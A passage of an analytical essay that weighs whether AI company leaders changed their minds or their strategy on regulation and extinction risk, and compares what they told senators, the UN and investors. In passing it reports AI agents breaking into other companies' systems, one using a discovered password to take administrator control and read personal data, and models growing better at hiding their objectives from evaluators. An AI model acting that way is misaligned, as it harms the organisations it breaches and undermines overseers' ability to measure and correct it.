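| Anthropic delays pretraining | At least six weeks in a close race | No |
| Anthropic waits 14 days before using new models for research on capabilities | Some speed, with safety research exempt | No |
| Anthropic proposes waits of 60 to 90 days | None yet | Yes, law |
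| Anthropic proposes national and international limits on pace | None yet | Yes, both |
| OpenAI pauses training | Weeks of work on its best models | No |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Revenue from a new model | No |
| OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence | None yet | Yes, it asks every leading lab to join |
| Musk endorses Amodei's call to slow down | None | Yes, Amodei's plan needs both |

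Google seems to have sped up. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article about Amodei's essay, says Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. It also quotes Logan Kilpatrick of Google, who said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", the same development that persuaded Amodei to slow down. KTVU reports that Gemini broke into three companies during a security test in May, and that Google disclosed this only in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

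It is hard to show that Hassabis is inconsistent, because he has not put a probability on the risk, and a company can treat extinction as a priority by doing safety research while it releases models. Google signed the White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors in September, along with xAI and others, but the accord is voluntary. Four releases in about five weeks are still easier to reconcile with a low estimate of the danger than a high one.

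Musk answered Amodei's September essay with "Dario is right." Outlook India mentions this alongside the $20 billion xAI had raised to speed up its own work. Musk can defend himself with the argument about rivals, as he did in 2023 when he said a pause wasn't realistic. But that argument is also a reason for him to press for binding rules, and his reply didn't propose any. xAI also doesn't appear to have announced a delay of its own during these months, even though Musk put the chance of annihilation at 20% in 2025.

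## How to tell a change of mind from a change of strategy

Suppose the head of a drug company spends years asking for stricter safety trials, then tells a legislature that such trials do more harm than good. He may have read new studies, or he may have a drug that is likely to fail them. He could give the same speech in either case, so finding out why he changed his position requires evidence from outside the speech.

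Altman's record on AI regulation is hard to interpret. In May 2023 he asked the Senate for an agency to license powerful AI systems. In May 2025 he told senators that a heavy-handed system of government approval would be "disastrous". In September 2026 his company asked Congress for mandatory safety rules. He may have changed his mind each time, or he may have changed his strategy, which is also honest if he admits it.

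### Five tests

Timing is the easiest thing to check. A leader who changes his message soon after new evidence appears may have been persuaded by it, but if his interests have just changed, they probably influenced him. George H. W. Bush dropped his support for abortion rights around the time he became Ronald Reagan's running mate in 1980. In *Party Position Change in American Politics* (2009), the political scientist David Karol found that sitting politicians often switch sides on an issue as the groups supporting their party change. But the same event can change both the evidence and a leader's interests. An election, for example, changes what is useful for a leader to say about regulation, and it also provides real information about what sort of regulators the country will get.

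It also matters whether the leader gave reasons when the message changed. A leader who explains what changed his mind gives other people a claim to check and accepts the embarrassment of having been wrong. But a competent speechwriter can find reasons for either side of almost any policy.

Private records can show whether someone said the same thing when the public wasn't listening. In internal documents, for example, tobacco companies acknowledged dangers that their executives disputed in public. But a private email has an audience too, and lawyers who publish emails choose the ones that help their side.

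In 1973 the economist Michael Spence showed that a degree can be evidence to employers that an applicant is able, even if she learned nothing useful, as long as less able people find it much harder to earn one. Similarly, an act is good evidence of sincerity only if an insincere person would lose more than he gains by it. Suppose a law would cost a company $1 billion, and the company's endorsement makes the law 2 percentage points more likely to pass. The endorsement then costs the company $20 million on average. If it also earns the company goodwill worth $50 million, the company will endorse the law even if it thinks the law is pointless.

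In 1997, James Fearon, a political scientist who studies how governments make threats credible, distinguished between giving something up at the outset and making a promise that would be embarrassing to break. A company that stops training a model gives something up at the outset, but it may have stopped for a reason other than a change of mind, such as avoiding a lawsuit.

Finally, a real change of mind tends to spread to related beliefs. If a man says he sold his beach house because he now thinks the sea is rising, but then buys another a mile down the coast, he probably sold the first for some other reason. This test can mislead because people often hold beliefs that don't fit together, and a careful strategist will adjust the rest of his story to match.

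### What Altman asked for

At the 2023 hearing, which Hendrix transcribed, Senator John Kennedy asked Altman what rules he would make if he were in charge. Altman proposed an agency that would license any AI effort above a certain level of capability and could take the license away. Models would have to pass safety tests before release, for example on whether they could copy themselves and escape, and independent experts would audit the results. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that existing models didn't need licenses. He wanted licensing as models approached artificial general intelligence, which he said might take a long time to reach.

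Two years later, Senator Ted Cruz asked Altman how harmful it would be to follow Europe and create a "heavy-handed prior approval" process. Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous." Cristiano Lima-Strong's summary of this as opposition to making developers vet their systems before release is too broad, because Cruz had asked about government approval. Altman also later told another senator that outside testers were a critical part of OpenAI's own process.

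Altman could have rejected a clumsy licensing system while still wanting a good one. But when Senator Brian Schatz asked him whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said only that it wasn't and that "some policy is good". Of the four witnesses, only he didn't think the country needed the National Institute of Standards and Technology to set AI standards, though he said it could help.

OpenAI's position in 2026 differs from both of these. In June the company published *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), which proposed a national framework based on state safety laws. According to CSO Online's *OpenAI responds to White House executive order on AI governance* (2026), OpenAI wanted mandatory federal evaluations of the most capable models before release, but did not want regulators to decide whether a company could release them.

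In September, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, went further. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), he called for mandatory testing, independent assessment and incident reporting at a handful of leading laboratories, and for governments to set shared standards for when development should slow or stop. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists "pre-deployment evaluation gates" among the requests. Lehane did not say who would decide whether a model had passed, and who decides is the main difference between a test and a license.

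NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* calls the September position a reversal. OpenAI may have changed less than that suggests, because someone could think, in both 2025 and 2026, that governments should require tests but have no veto. That view is harder to reconcile with the license Altman wanted in 2023.

### Changing a policy without changing a risk estimate

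Someone can turn against licensing without becoming any less afraid of AI. Licensing is worth having if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*,

where *p* is the chance of catastrophe without it, *r* is the share of that risk it would remove, *L* is how bad a catastrophe would be, and *C* is the cost of licensing, including delayed medicines and any advantage it gives to China.

Suppose a leader puts *p* at 10% and thinks licensing would remove a fifth of the risk, or 2 percentage points. If he considers the downsides of licensing as bad as 1 percentage point of risk, he should support it. If he then watches regulators work and decides that licensing would remove only a twentieth of the risk, or half a point, he should oppose it, even though his *p* is still 10%.

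Altman's explanation to Schatz fits this pattern. He said that as he had learned more about "how the world works", he had become more afraid that policy could go too far. That is a claim about regulation and gives no reason to think that AI had become safer. He also called the risk of extinction "very low" in July 2026, between OpenAI's June blueprint and its September appeal to Congress. These positions are compatible, since mandatory tests may be cheap enough to justify even if the risk is small.

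### From licensing to "disastrous"

Altman's interests had changed by May 2025. Donald Trump had returned to office promising to remove barriers to AI, and in January Altman had joined him to announce Stargate, a $500 billion plan to build data centers. But OpenAI had begun resisting rules before the election. Lovely notes in Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* that OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill, in 2024. So a wish to please Trump can't be the whole explanation, although a wish to avoid binding rules might be.

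Altman also gave senators some new evidence. He said Europeans often had to wait for OpenAI's new features because models had to go through a long process first. That delay is a real drawback, and he gave it as a reason for his position. He also argued that America's lead over China was small and that bad rules on data or construction could end it. In his remark about learning how the world works, he admitted that his view had changed, but he didn't say what he had learned. His written statement doesn't mention licensing.

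He lost little by taking either position. In 2023 senators from both parties praised him for requesting rules that no bill yet contained. In 2025 he agreed with the committee's chairman, who had opened the hearing by attacking European regulation.

The change looks worst next to his other beliefs. In *Testimony of Sam Altman*, Altman (2025) wrote that OpenAI was confident of reaching artificial general intelligence while Trump was in office, which means by January 2029. He had wanted licensing for this development in 2023. By his own account, it had since gone from possibly a long way off to less than four years away, so his argument for licensing should have become more urgent.

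One other belief in the same testimony does fit the new policy. He wrote that "the good will outweigh the bad by orders of magnitude". If that means at least a hundredfold, and if catastrophe would be as bad as abundance would be good, he must have put the chance of catastrophe at about 1% or less. That estimate is consistent with signing the 2023 statement, but it would have given him less reason to accept costly rules. He didn't say what had made him so confident, and he may have meant only a future in which AI is safe, a condition he named in the previous paragraph of the testimony.

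On this evidence, strategy probably explains most of the change. He may have lost some faith in regulators, but that doesn't explain why he stopped asking for a good licensing agency just as he thought one would soon be needed.

### What the emails and the Musk trial add

The most useful private record of Altman's early views is an email he sent Musk on 25 May 2015, which later became an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit. Altman wrote that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. He proposed a new laboratory and said it would aggressively support regulation. The email matches what he was saying publicly that year, so he probably wasn't inventing his fears for the public. But he was trying to recruit Musk, who was already well known for fearing AI.

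In June 2023, a month after Altman's first Senate hearing, *TIME* published a report by Billy Perrigo on OpenAI's lobbying in Europe. Perrigo had obtained a 2022 paper in which the company told European officials that its GPT-3 model was not, by itself, a high-risk system. Critics cite this as evidence that OpenAI asked for rules in public and resisted them in private. The paper doesn't quite contradict Altman's testimony, though, because he had told senators that licensing was for future systems.

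The trial produced much more material, though most of it concerns money and control. Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years. In 2024 he sued Altman and Brockman, accusing them of "stealing a charity" by turning it into a business. In May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, an advisory jury found that he had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the claims. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that Musk planned to appeal. Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* points out that the jury never reached the question of whether Altman and Brockman had broken a duty to the charity, so the verdict is not evidence of whether they kept their promises.

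*Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that the evidence included Brockman's diaries and hundreds of pages of emails, texts and meeting notes. In some of the texts, Musk and Zuckerberg discussed a possible joint bid for OpenAI. OpenAI's lawyers alleged that Musk had known about the plans for a for-profit company since at least 2017 and had pushed for one himself. If so, his complaint about profit looks opportunistic, but that is weak evidence about whether he fears AI.

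The timing of Musk's conduct in 2023 is more suspicious, but we can't infer his motive from it. In the same month that he incorporated xAI, he signed the open letter calling for a pause on the most powerful systems. A pause would have let a newcomer catch up, but someone who sincerely feared the leading systems would also have wanted one.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, gave the most damaging testimony about Altman. According to Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*, she described him as someone who would tell one person one thing and another person "completely the opposite". When Musk's lawyer put this to him, Altman said he had not seen the testimony. Murati's description remains an allegation. If it is accurate, people should put less trust in everything Altman says, including his warnings and his promises, but they still wouldn't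 know which of his positions on regulation he believed.

### From "disastrous" to mandatory rules

OpenAI's change in 2026 began before the attack on Hugging Face in July. The company published its blueprint on 3 June, more than a month before the attack and one day after the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI. On 15 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible for the attack, Lehane's *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) already praised safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. The attack probably made OpenAI more willing to accept rules. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) connects the September appeal both to AI that speeds up its own development and to OpenAI's agents going rogue.

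The company's interests had shifted as well. The White House and several states were already writing rules, so the company had more to gain from shaping them than from opposing them. It also needed to reassure the public after the attack.

OpenAI gave its reasons more clearly this time. Lehane announced support for four California bills and wrote that the company had not endorsed some of them before, but had reconsidered because of a recent jump in capabilities. This is close to what a sincere person would say, but it somewhat understates OpenAI's earlier opposition. NDTV reports that the company had lobbied against some of the bills. Lehane also didn't mention Altman's use of the word "disastrous".

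The endorsements required fairly little sacrifice. All four bills had already passed the legislature. One puts duties on companies that sell synthetic DNA, another regulates AI auditors, and a third sets up a process for approving independent assessors. Only the fourth, which requires age checks, audits and parental controls for children's use of companion chatbots, would clearly impose costs on a company like OpenAI.

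Other requests would burden OpenAI more. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that the company had asked California to add rules to SB 53, the state's main AI safety law. Lehane later said that one change it had sought would require developers to promptly notify any organization whose security their models had breached. That is an awkward rule for OpenAI to propose after what happened to Hugging Face. National rules would also bind the company if Congress passed them. According to a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), however, the June blueprint reads like a list of obligations but is a sequence of steps with unstated prerequisites. If those prerequisites are never met, nobody will be able to enforce the duties OpenAI has offered to accept.

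Related beliefs changed a good deal. In 2025 Altman warned that regulation might cause America to lose its lead. In September 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Backs Federal AI Safety Framework As Capabilities Race Ahead*, he wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". He also said that companies should start on common safety measures without waiting for a law or an antitrust exemption. OpenAI had previously wanted Congress rather than the states to regulate AI, but now it encouraged states to act first. It had also paused some of its training, which was a far greater sacrifice than an endorsement.

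The trial ended in May, so it provides no evidence about this change. But OpenAI explained this change better than the one in 2025 and gave up more to act on it. The company probably did change its mind about policy, though its interests made that easier.

### Whether fear is marketing

Some critics think the warnings were never sincere, because warnings make a product sound powerful and encourage rules that large companies can afford more easily than small ones. If compliance cost $50 million a year, it would take up 0.25% of revenue at a company with $20 billion in revenue and half at a start-up with $100 million. NDTV reports that critics close to the White House made this complaint about OpenAI's proposals in September.

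Altman and Lehane both answered that the rules should spare small developers. That exemption protects a start-up with $100 million in revenue as long as its models are weak, but not one that is about to catch up with OpenAI, which is the start-up OpenAI has most reason to fear. But any rule aimed at dangerous models has this effect, so we can't infer from it that the rule's supporters are insincere.

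Lovely replied in December 2024 that if fear of extinction were good for business, more technology companies would spread it. Nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were then technology firms, but Musk was the only leader of a large technology firm who explicitly called AI an existential risk. Andy Jassy of Amazon left extinction out of his letter to shareholders that April. When asked about it on television, Tim Cook of Apple called for regulation and didn't answer the question.

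The best evidence for Lovely's view is a private meeting between Zuckerberg and Musk in 2014. According to Cade Metz's account, which Obsolete cites, Zuckerberg arranged it because he wanted Musk to tone down his warnings. He worried that they would make lawmakers think companies like Facebook might do harm, so the head of one of the largest technology companies evidently thought fear was bad for business.

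The reply is weaker for companies that mainly sell advanced AI models. Nvidia sells chips and Amazon sells computing power and groceries, so neither needs customers to believe that it alone can handle a dangerous technology. OpenAI and Anthropic might benefit from that belief. A reader of Lovely's essay made a similar point about Microsoft, whose subsidiary GitHub and partner OpenAI each made an argument that suited its own business. GitHub argued for exempting open-source AI from regulation, while OpenAI argued that the most powerful models shouldn't be open.

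Fear of AI has also helped raise money at least once. Musk helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million partly because he was afraid of what Google might build. But he was already afraid before Altman wrote to him, and people who sincerely fear a danger also raise money to deal with it.

If leaders used fear mainly to attract investors, they should warn most when they need the most money. Altman did the reverse for much of the boom. He published "The Intelligence Age", which doesn't mention extinction, in September 2024, just before OpenAI announced that it had raised $6.6 billion. His record fits the theory better in 2026, when his warnings returned as the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. By then, however, OpenAI's agents had broken into another company, which was unlikely to attract investors.

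Lovely also quotes an anonymous employee of a leading AI company who had discussed the subject privately with most of the people involved and thought their concern was usually genuine. This is only one insider's impression, but together with Zuckerberg's dinner and the 2015 email, it makes insincerity a poor general explanation of the warnings, though some may have been useful to the people who gave them.

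### Whether hope is marketing

People question the promises less often than the warnings, although there is a stronger case that the promises are marketing. Nearly every company benefits when customers and investors expect great things of its products. Jassy told Amazon's shareholders that the benefits of generative AI would "astound us all". In his 2025 testimony to Congress, Altman promised an age in which everyone's life could be better than anyone's is today, then said that "infrastructure is destiny" and that OpenAI needed much more infrastructure.

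Promises of abundance are weak evidence of what a leader believes. Suppose 90% of executives who expect abundance promise it in public, and so do 85% of those who privately doubt it. Believers are then only 1.06 times as likely as doubters to make the promise, so hearing it should barely change anyone's opinion of the speaker's sincerity. A warning of extinction is stronger evidence, since most large companies avoid giving one. If 40% of worried executives give such a warning and only 10% of unworried ones do, worried executives are four times as likely to give it.

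None of this shows that the promises are false or insincere. Salesmen often believe in what they sell, and Amodei said he had kept quiet about AI's benefits for years because he didn't want to sound like a propagandist. But a critic who dismisses the warnings because they serve the companies' interests has even more reason to dismiss the promises.

### Verdicts

| Case | Most important evidence | Verdict |
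|---|---|---|
| Altman drops licensing, 2023 to 2025 | He thought artificial general intelligence was closer, yet stopped asking for the agency he had wanted to oversee it | Probably strategy, perhaps with some real loss of faith in regulators |
| OpenAI backs mandatory rules, 2025 to 2026 | It gave reasons, changed related positions and paused training | Probably a change of mind about policy, which its interests made easier |
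| Altman's estimate of the risk of extinction, 2023 to 2026 | He never gave a percentage | Cannot be told |
| Amodei calls for a slowdown, September 2026 | He explained what had changed, and his company later delayed a model | Change of mind about speed, not about the size of the risk |
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause, February 2026 | The new policy depends on how close its rivals are | Openly stated change of strategy |
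| Musk calls for a pause and founds xAI, 2023 | A pause suited both his fears and his new company | Cannot be told |
| Nadella in 2023, and Pichai from 2023 to 2025 | Neither explained why his emphasis changed | Cannot be told |
| Hassabis, 2023 to 2025 | One signature and one conditional promise | No clear change to test |
| Fear is marketing | Most large technology companies play the risk down | Unlikely as a general explanation, possible for particular warnings |
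| Hope is marketing | Almost every company promises benefits, whatever its leader believes | Likely to be part of the explanation, but sincerity cannot be told |

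## Whether leaders tell different audiences different things

Suppose a man selling his car tells a young couple about the new tires and a retired engineer about the low mileage. This difference in emphasis does no harm, because both claims are true and each buyer hears what interests him. If the seller tells neither of them that the brakes fail in wet weather, he has misled both by omission. If he tells the couple that the car has never crashed and the engineer that it has crashed twice, he has contradicted himself.

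The same distinctions apply to AI leaders, but a fair comparison needs statements that one person made at about the same time, so that a change of mind can't explain the difference.

Differences in emphasis are normal because audiences want different things. If cancer researchers invite Hassabis to talk about proteins, he doesn't mislead them by leaving out the risk of extinction. An omission misleads when the missing fact would have changed the audience's decision and the audience could reasonably expect the speaker to mention it. People deciding whether to buy a company's shares can therefore expect to hear more about its dangers than people reading about its new chatbot.

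### Washington and Brussels in 2023

Within two weeks in May 2023, Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing agency, called for international oversight of superintelligence, and signed the statement on extinction risk. In June, Perrigo revealed in *TIME* what OpenAI had been telling European officials while they drafted the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI.

The Act's strictest duties, such as human oversight, apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Legislators were considering an amendment to add any system whose text or images people might mistake for authentic human work. In its September 2022 paper, OpenAI called this unnecessary and argued that a separate rule on labeling AI-generated content would be enough. In June of that year, its staff had told officials they were worried that general-purpose systems would count as high-risk by default. The version the European Parliament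 approved in June 2023 left the amendment out and gave makers of general-purpose systems lighter duties, such as assessing risks and disclosing copyrighted training material. Google and Microsoft had lobbied in the same direction, so it's hard to tell how much difference OpenAI made. The company told *TIME* that European policymakers had asked for its views, and that the Act had changed a great deal since.

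The paper is hard to compare with the Senate testimony because it came eight months earlier, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 were both released in between. A company could sincerely have come to favor rules more during those months.

Altman's remark in London on 24 May 2023 allows a better comparison, because he made it only eight days after the Senate hearing. He told reporters that OpenAI would try to comply with the AI Act, but would "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't. Two days later he wrote on Twitter that the company had no plans to leave. His position in London was compatible with his position in Washington, since he wanted licenses for much more powerful systems and objected to heavy obligations on the ones OpenAI was already selling. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, published that same week, made this distinction explicitly, proposing oversight only for models above a high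 threshold of capability.

The difference in emphasis still suited OpenAI. Americans mostly heard it welcome rules not yet written for systems not yet built, while Europeans heard it object to a law that would soon bind its products. A senator who wanted to know how OpenAI would react to a real bill would have learned more from the European paper than from the testimony, but the paper wasn't public until June. Leaving those objections out of the testimony was misleading, though the omission was fairly small because Altman did tell the senators that existing models didn't need licenses.

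### A resignation that reached the public

In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and posted a warning that the leading AI companies were "gambling with our lives". The exchange that followed, in which Evan Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, reached millions of people. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reported that fears about extinction had spread beyond the AI industry that week, and that the singer Sheryl Crow had joined the conversation.

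Hubinger's estimate wasn't new to people who follow AI. Amodei had given a range of 10% to 25% on a podcast in 2023, and 25% on stage in Washington almost exactly a year before Coxon resigned. But few people outside the field listen to long podcasts about AI or attend conferences on it, so most of the public may not have heard these estimates.

People inside and outside the laboratories also compare the number with different things. A researcher at Anthropic has probably met colleagues who say 50%, and may hear 10% as a moderate opinion from someone who is very unsure. A hospital worker or bus driver is more likely to think of a plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing. That comparison is reasonable, because the risk is no smaller just because people in the laboratories have had years to get used to the figure.

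The circumstances also made the news more believable. Many people discount a chief executive's warnings as advertising, but someone who resigns has no product to promote. Hubinger had reason to keep quiet, since his employer was preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face only two months earlier, which made it easier to imagine an AI system out of control.

Anthropic's chief executive had publicly given estimates at least as high, so the episode doesn't show that the company had hidden anything. But the shock at Hubinger's post suggests that the company had left many people unaware of what its senior people thought, even though they cared about it. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* within days, so a much larger audience than usual was waiting for it.

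### What each audience heard in the autumn of 2026

The following months are unusually good for comparing what leaders tell different audiences, because Altman and Amodei both spoke to several within a few weeks. On 23 September, both addressed the United Nations Security Council. *Anthropic's IPO pitch embraces AI's promise and peril*, a Reuters analysis in The Straits Times, is the source for Amodei's remarks there.

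| Speaker | Date in 2026 | Audience | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | August | Podcast listeners | His main worry is that a few people will control AI |
| Altman | 3 September | Readers of Axios | "It has all gone quite well so far" |
| Altman | 14 September | Followers on X | "We could lose control of the future to AI" |
| Altman | 23 September | UN Security Council | Developers shouldn't train systems without a strong case that people can control them |
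| Altman | 18 November | Business audience at DealBook | Handing control to AI is a "terrible idea" |
| Altman and Brockman | 30 November | Readers of their essay | Superintelligence needs limits, and building should continue in the meantime |
| Amodei | 12 September | Readers of his essay | AI could cure most major diseases, and companies should slow down |
| Anthropic | 22 September | Customers and developers | Claude Opus 5.5 is its best and most powerful model yet |
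| Amodei | 23 September | UN Security Council | AI is a "global opportunity and global threat" at the same time |
| Anthropic | 26 October | Investors | AI could help cure cancer, and could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" |
| Musk | September | Followers on X | "Dario is right" |

Altman's message changed over time much more than it varied by audience. Before 14 September he sounded fairly relaxed about losing control of AI, both to podcast listeners and to Axios. Afterwards he warned about it to his followers, to diplomats and to businesspeople. His posts on X were public and came before his UN speech, so the contrast between that speech and the August podcast doesn't show that he saved his fears for governments.

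Amodei told the diplomats much the same thing as he told the readers of his essay, and he put the hope and the fear in one sentence. He also told them that "no company and no nation can manage this alone", which matches his request for an agreement among companies and governments.

The launch of Opus 5.5 is harder to reconcile with Amodei's public statements. Anthropic released the model ten days after he asked the industry to improve its models more slowly, and one day before he spoke at the UN. Customers expect a product announcement to describe the product, so what Anthropic told them differed from his warnings only in emphasis. Whether it should have released the model is a question about its conduct rather than about whether it told different audiences different things.

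It is harder to tell whether Musk and Hassabis say different things to different audiences. Musk's three-word statement has no detail to compare with what he tells other audiences. The Straits Times reports that Amodei's counterparts at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI joined his call for a slowdown, which would mean that Hassabis publicly favored caution that September. Google then released several models in quick succession, but this too is evidence of conduct rather than of what he told another audience.

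### What Anthropic told investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public has to publish a prospectus describing its business, its finances and the risks to investors. Anthropic filed its first draft confidentially in June 2026. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that a few days later Anthropic suggested in a blog post that the world might benefit from slower AI development, and that critics have long accused the company of "doom marketing". Reuters saw a later draft of the prospectus in September, and the public version appeared on 26 October.

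The Associated Press, in a report carried by Mint, counted 93 pages of "risk factors" in the 335-page document, or about 28%. SpaceX, which owns xAI and sold shares to the public in June, devoted 38 of its 277 pages to risks, or about 14%, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. In its September draft, Anthropic devoted 80 pages to risks and 48 to describing its business.

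Most of those pages concern ordinary business problems, such as losing staff, paying for computing power and depending on a few large customers. The warning about humanity appears in at least three forms:

- Mint quotes a passage in which advanced AI poses catastrophic or existential risks if people build and run it without enough safeguards, particularly if someone misuses it as a weapon or lets it act with "a high degree of autonomy".
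- Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) quotes a version about risks to society from AI that developers handle irresponsibly. Anthropic adds that it works to reduce such risks, but that there is "no assurance" it will succeed.
- LBC's *AI can help cure cancer, Anthropic suggests* quotes a passage on public narratives about AI. There the existential risk is the last item in a list of things people worry about, after lost jobs and misuse.

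These passages differ in how much Anthropic admits. The last one could be true even if the danger were imaginary, since a company can lose customers over a false rumor. In the other two, the danger is real but depends on someone behaving badly. Without the sentence about "no assurance", a reader might conclude that a responsible company like Anthropic has little to do with the danger. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, adds that Anthropic acknowledged that people "within our organization" share the concern, which was already clear from Hubinger's post.

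Anthropic also made large promises to investors. The founders wrote in a letter to prospective shareholders that building AI means harnessing "cognition itself", and that anything so powerful "can be used for ill as well as good". They described the company as one founded largely to help the world get the benefits and avoid the dangers. LBC reports that the diseases AI might cure include cancer, Alzheimer's and heart disease. Elsewhere Anthropic wrote that an "abundance of AI" will change every sector of the economy more than electricity or the internet did, according to Saini and Wang, in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs*. (Plenty of AI isn't the same thing as plenty for everyone, so this is a smaller promise than it sounds.)

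The promises are worded with the same legal caution as the warnings. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop advanced AI for the benefit of humanity, and the Los Angeles Times counted 42 uses of the capitalized phrase "Company Purpose", but Anthropic told investors it could not assure them that it would achieve that purpose. Investors received a more carefully qualified promise than readers of Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* did.

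### Why a prospectus lists every risk

American law gives companies a strong reason to disclose too much. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the prospectus left out an important fact it should have included, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. Specific warnings also help a company defend its optimistic predictions in court. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the importance of an uncertain event depends on its probability and its size, so even an unlikely disaster can be worth disclosing if it is big enough.

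Suppose lawyers think there is one chance in a thousand that leaving out a particular risk will lead to a $10 billion judgment. Leaving it out costs the company $10 million on average, while including it takes only a few sentences. Lawyers who reason like this about every risk will produce a very long list, and readers can't tell from it which dangers seriously worry the company's leaders. Jay Ritter, a University of Florida professor who studies share offerings, makes the same general point in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, noting that long lists are common.

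Avoiding lawsuits is an odd reason to disclose a risk of extinction, because nobody would be left to sue. The State of AI, a website on the industry, pointed out that securities law assumes the worst outcome is financial. It predicted that Anthropic would describe the danger as a risk of reputational harm, new regulation and lawsuits. That was partly right, because although Anthropic used the word "existential", much of the surrounding text concerns the company's prospects. For example, it warned that a serious accident with anyone's AI could cause a public backlash and "adversely affect our business".

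Anthropic probably had little choice about mentioning the danger in its prospectus. Amodei had publicly put the chance of things going really badly at 25%, and if the prospectus had left the danger out, any lawyer suing the company after a lesser disaster would have cited that figure as evidence that it knew of the risk. His earlier warnings to the public therefore probably help explain the warning to investors.

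The warning may also have barely lowered what investors would pay for Anthropic's shares. The risk of extinction gives them no financial reason to choose a savings account instead, since the money in it would be worthless too. Mowshowitz similarly jokes that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if everyone died. A breach that leads to lawsuits, or a delay that lets OpenAI get ahead, is a much better reason to pay less for the shares. In the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research said the more immediate issue for investors was how misbehaving models could affect the company's growth.

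The timing of investors' valuation cuts fits this argument. The existential warning was in the news from late September, when people expected a valuation of about $2 trillion. Saini and Wang report that some investors cut their valuations from roughly $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion in a single week of October, after Anthropic disclosed financial details at an event. Stock markets were also falling, so the details may not explain the whole drop, but the warning had already been public for several weeks.

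### Candid compared with what?

Many reporters found the prospectus astonishing. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, called it "unusually candid" and wrote that no company in modern history had gone to such existential extremes. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News that investors were funding a race to more autonomous AI while the company admitted that capability might outpace safety, which he called "not an ordinary technology risk". But the Los Angeles Times column called the document a fair example of its genre.

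Mowshowitz read the same document and thought Anthropic had played down the danger "quite a lot". He complains that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats alignment mostly as a routine problem, and understates how much Anthropic would give up for safety. He thinks the company wants credit for a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business.

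The reporters compared Anthropic's prospectus with other companies' prospectuses, while Mowshowitz compared it with what Anthropic says elsewhere. They can both be right, but only his comparison tests whether the company tells different audiences different things. By that standard, investors got a weaker warning. Six weeks earlier, Amodei had told readers of his essay that a swarm of faulty agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. The passages on existential risk that reporters quoted from the prospectus contain no date or probability.

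Mowshowitz's complaint about the passive voice is a little unfair. In the September draft, Anthropic wrote that "our development of highly advanced models" could increase the risk of harm, which clearly identifies who is responsible. Some of the company's specific admissions were also embarrassing, and more informative than the famous phrase. Mills reports that four of its models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests, and that one used a password it had discovered to take administrator control and read someone's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own. According to Nolan, the company also wrote that its models had become better at concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure their alignment "may decline". Anthropic also doubted that the whole insurance industry could cover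 a catastrophic accident.

The biggest difference between audiences concerns AI that improves itself. In his essay, Amodei argued that AI is speeding up its own development by helping to build its successors, and gave this as a reason to slow down. Mowshowitz reports that in the prospectus for investors, this same process, which Anthropic calls "closing the loop", is the core of the business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve it.

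Those messages don't contradict each other. A cyclist can believe he will lose unless he takes drugs and still want the organizers to test everyone. Anthropic also told both audiences that slowing down depends on others. The New Indian Express' *Anthropic warns investors AI could threaten humanity in its IPO prospectus* reports that in June the company preferred a coordinated slowdown to acting alone. Mowshowitz found the same condition in the prospectus, which commits Anthropic only to admitting outside evaluators. But anyone who read only the essay would have underestimated how much Anthropic's business depends on the AI development Amodei wants to slow.

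Hindustan Times notes that Anthropic also didn't tell investors what its safety work costs, though it called the work "resource-intensive", with unclear returns. The company had said separately that safety received about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July. That figure is more useful than a longer list of risks for judging whether Anthropic means its warnings.

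### SpaceX and OpenAI

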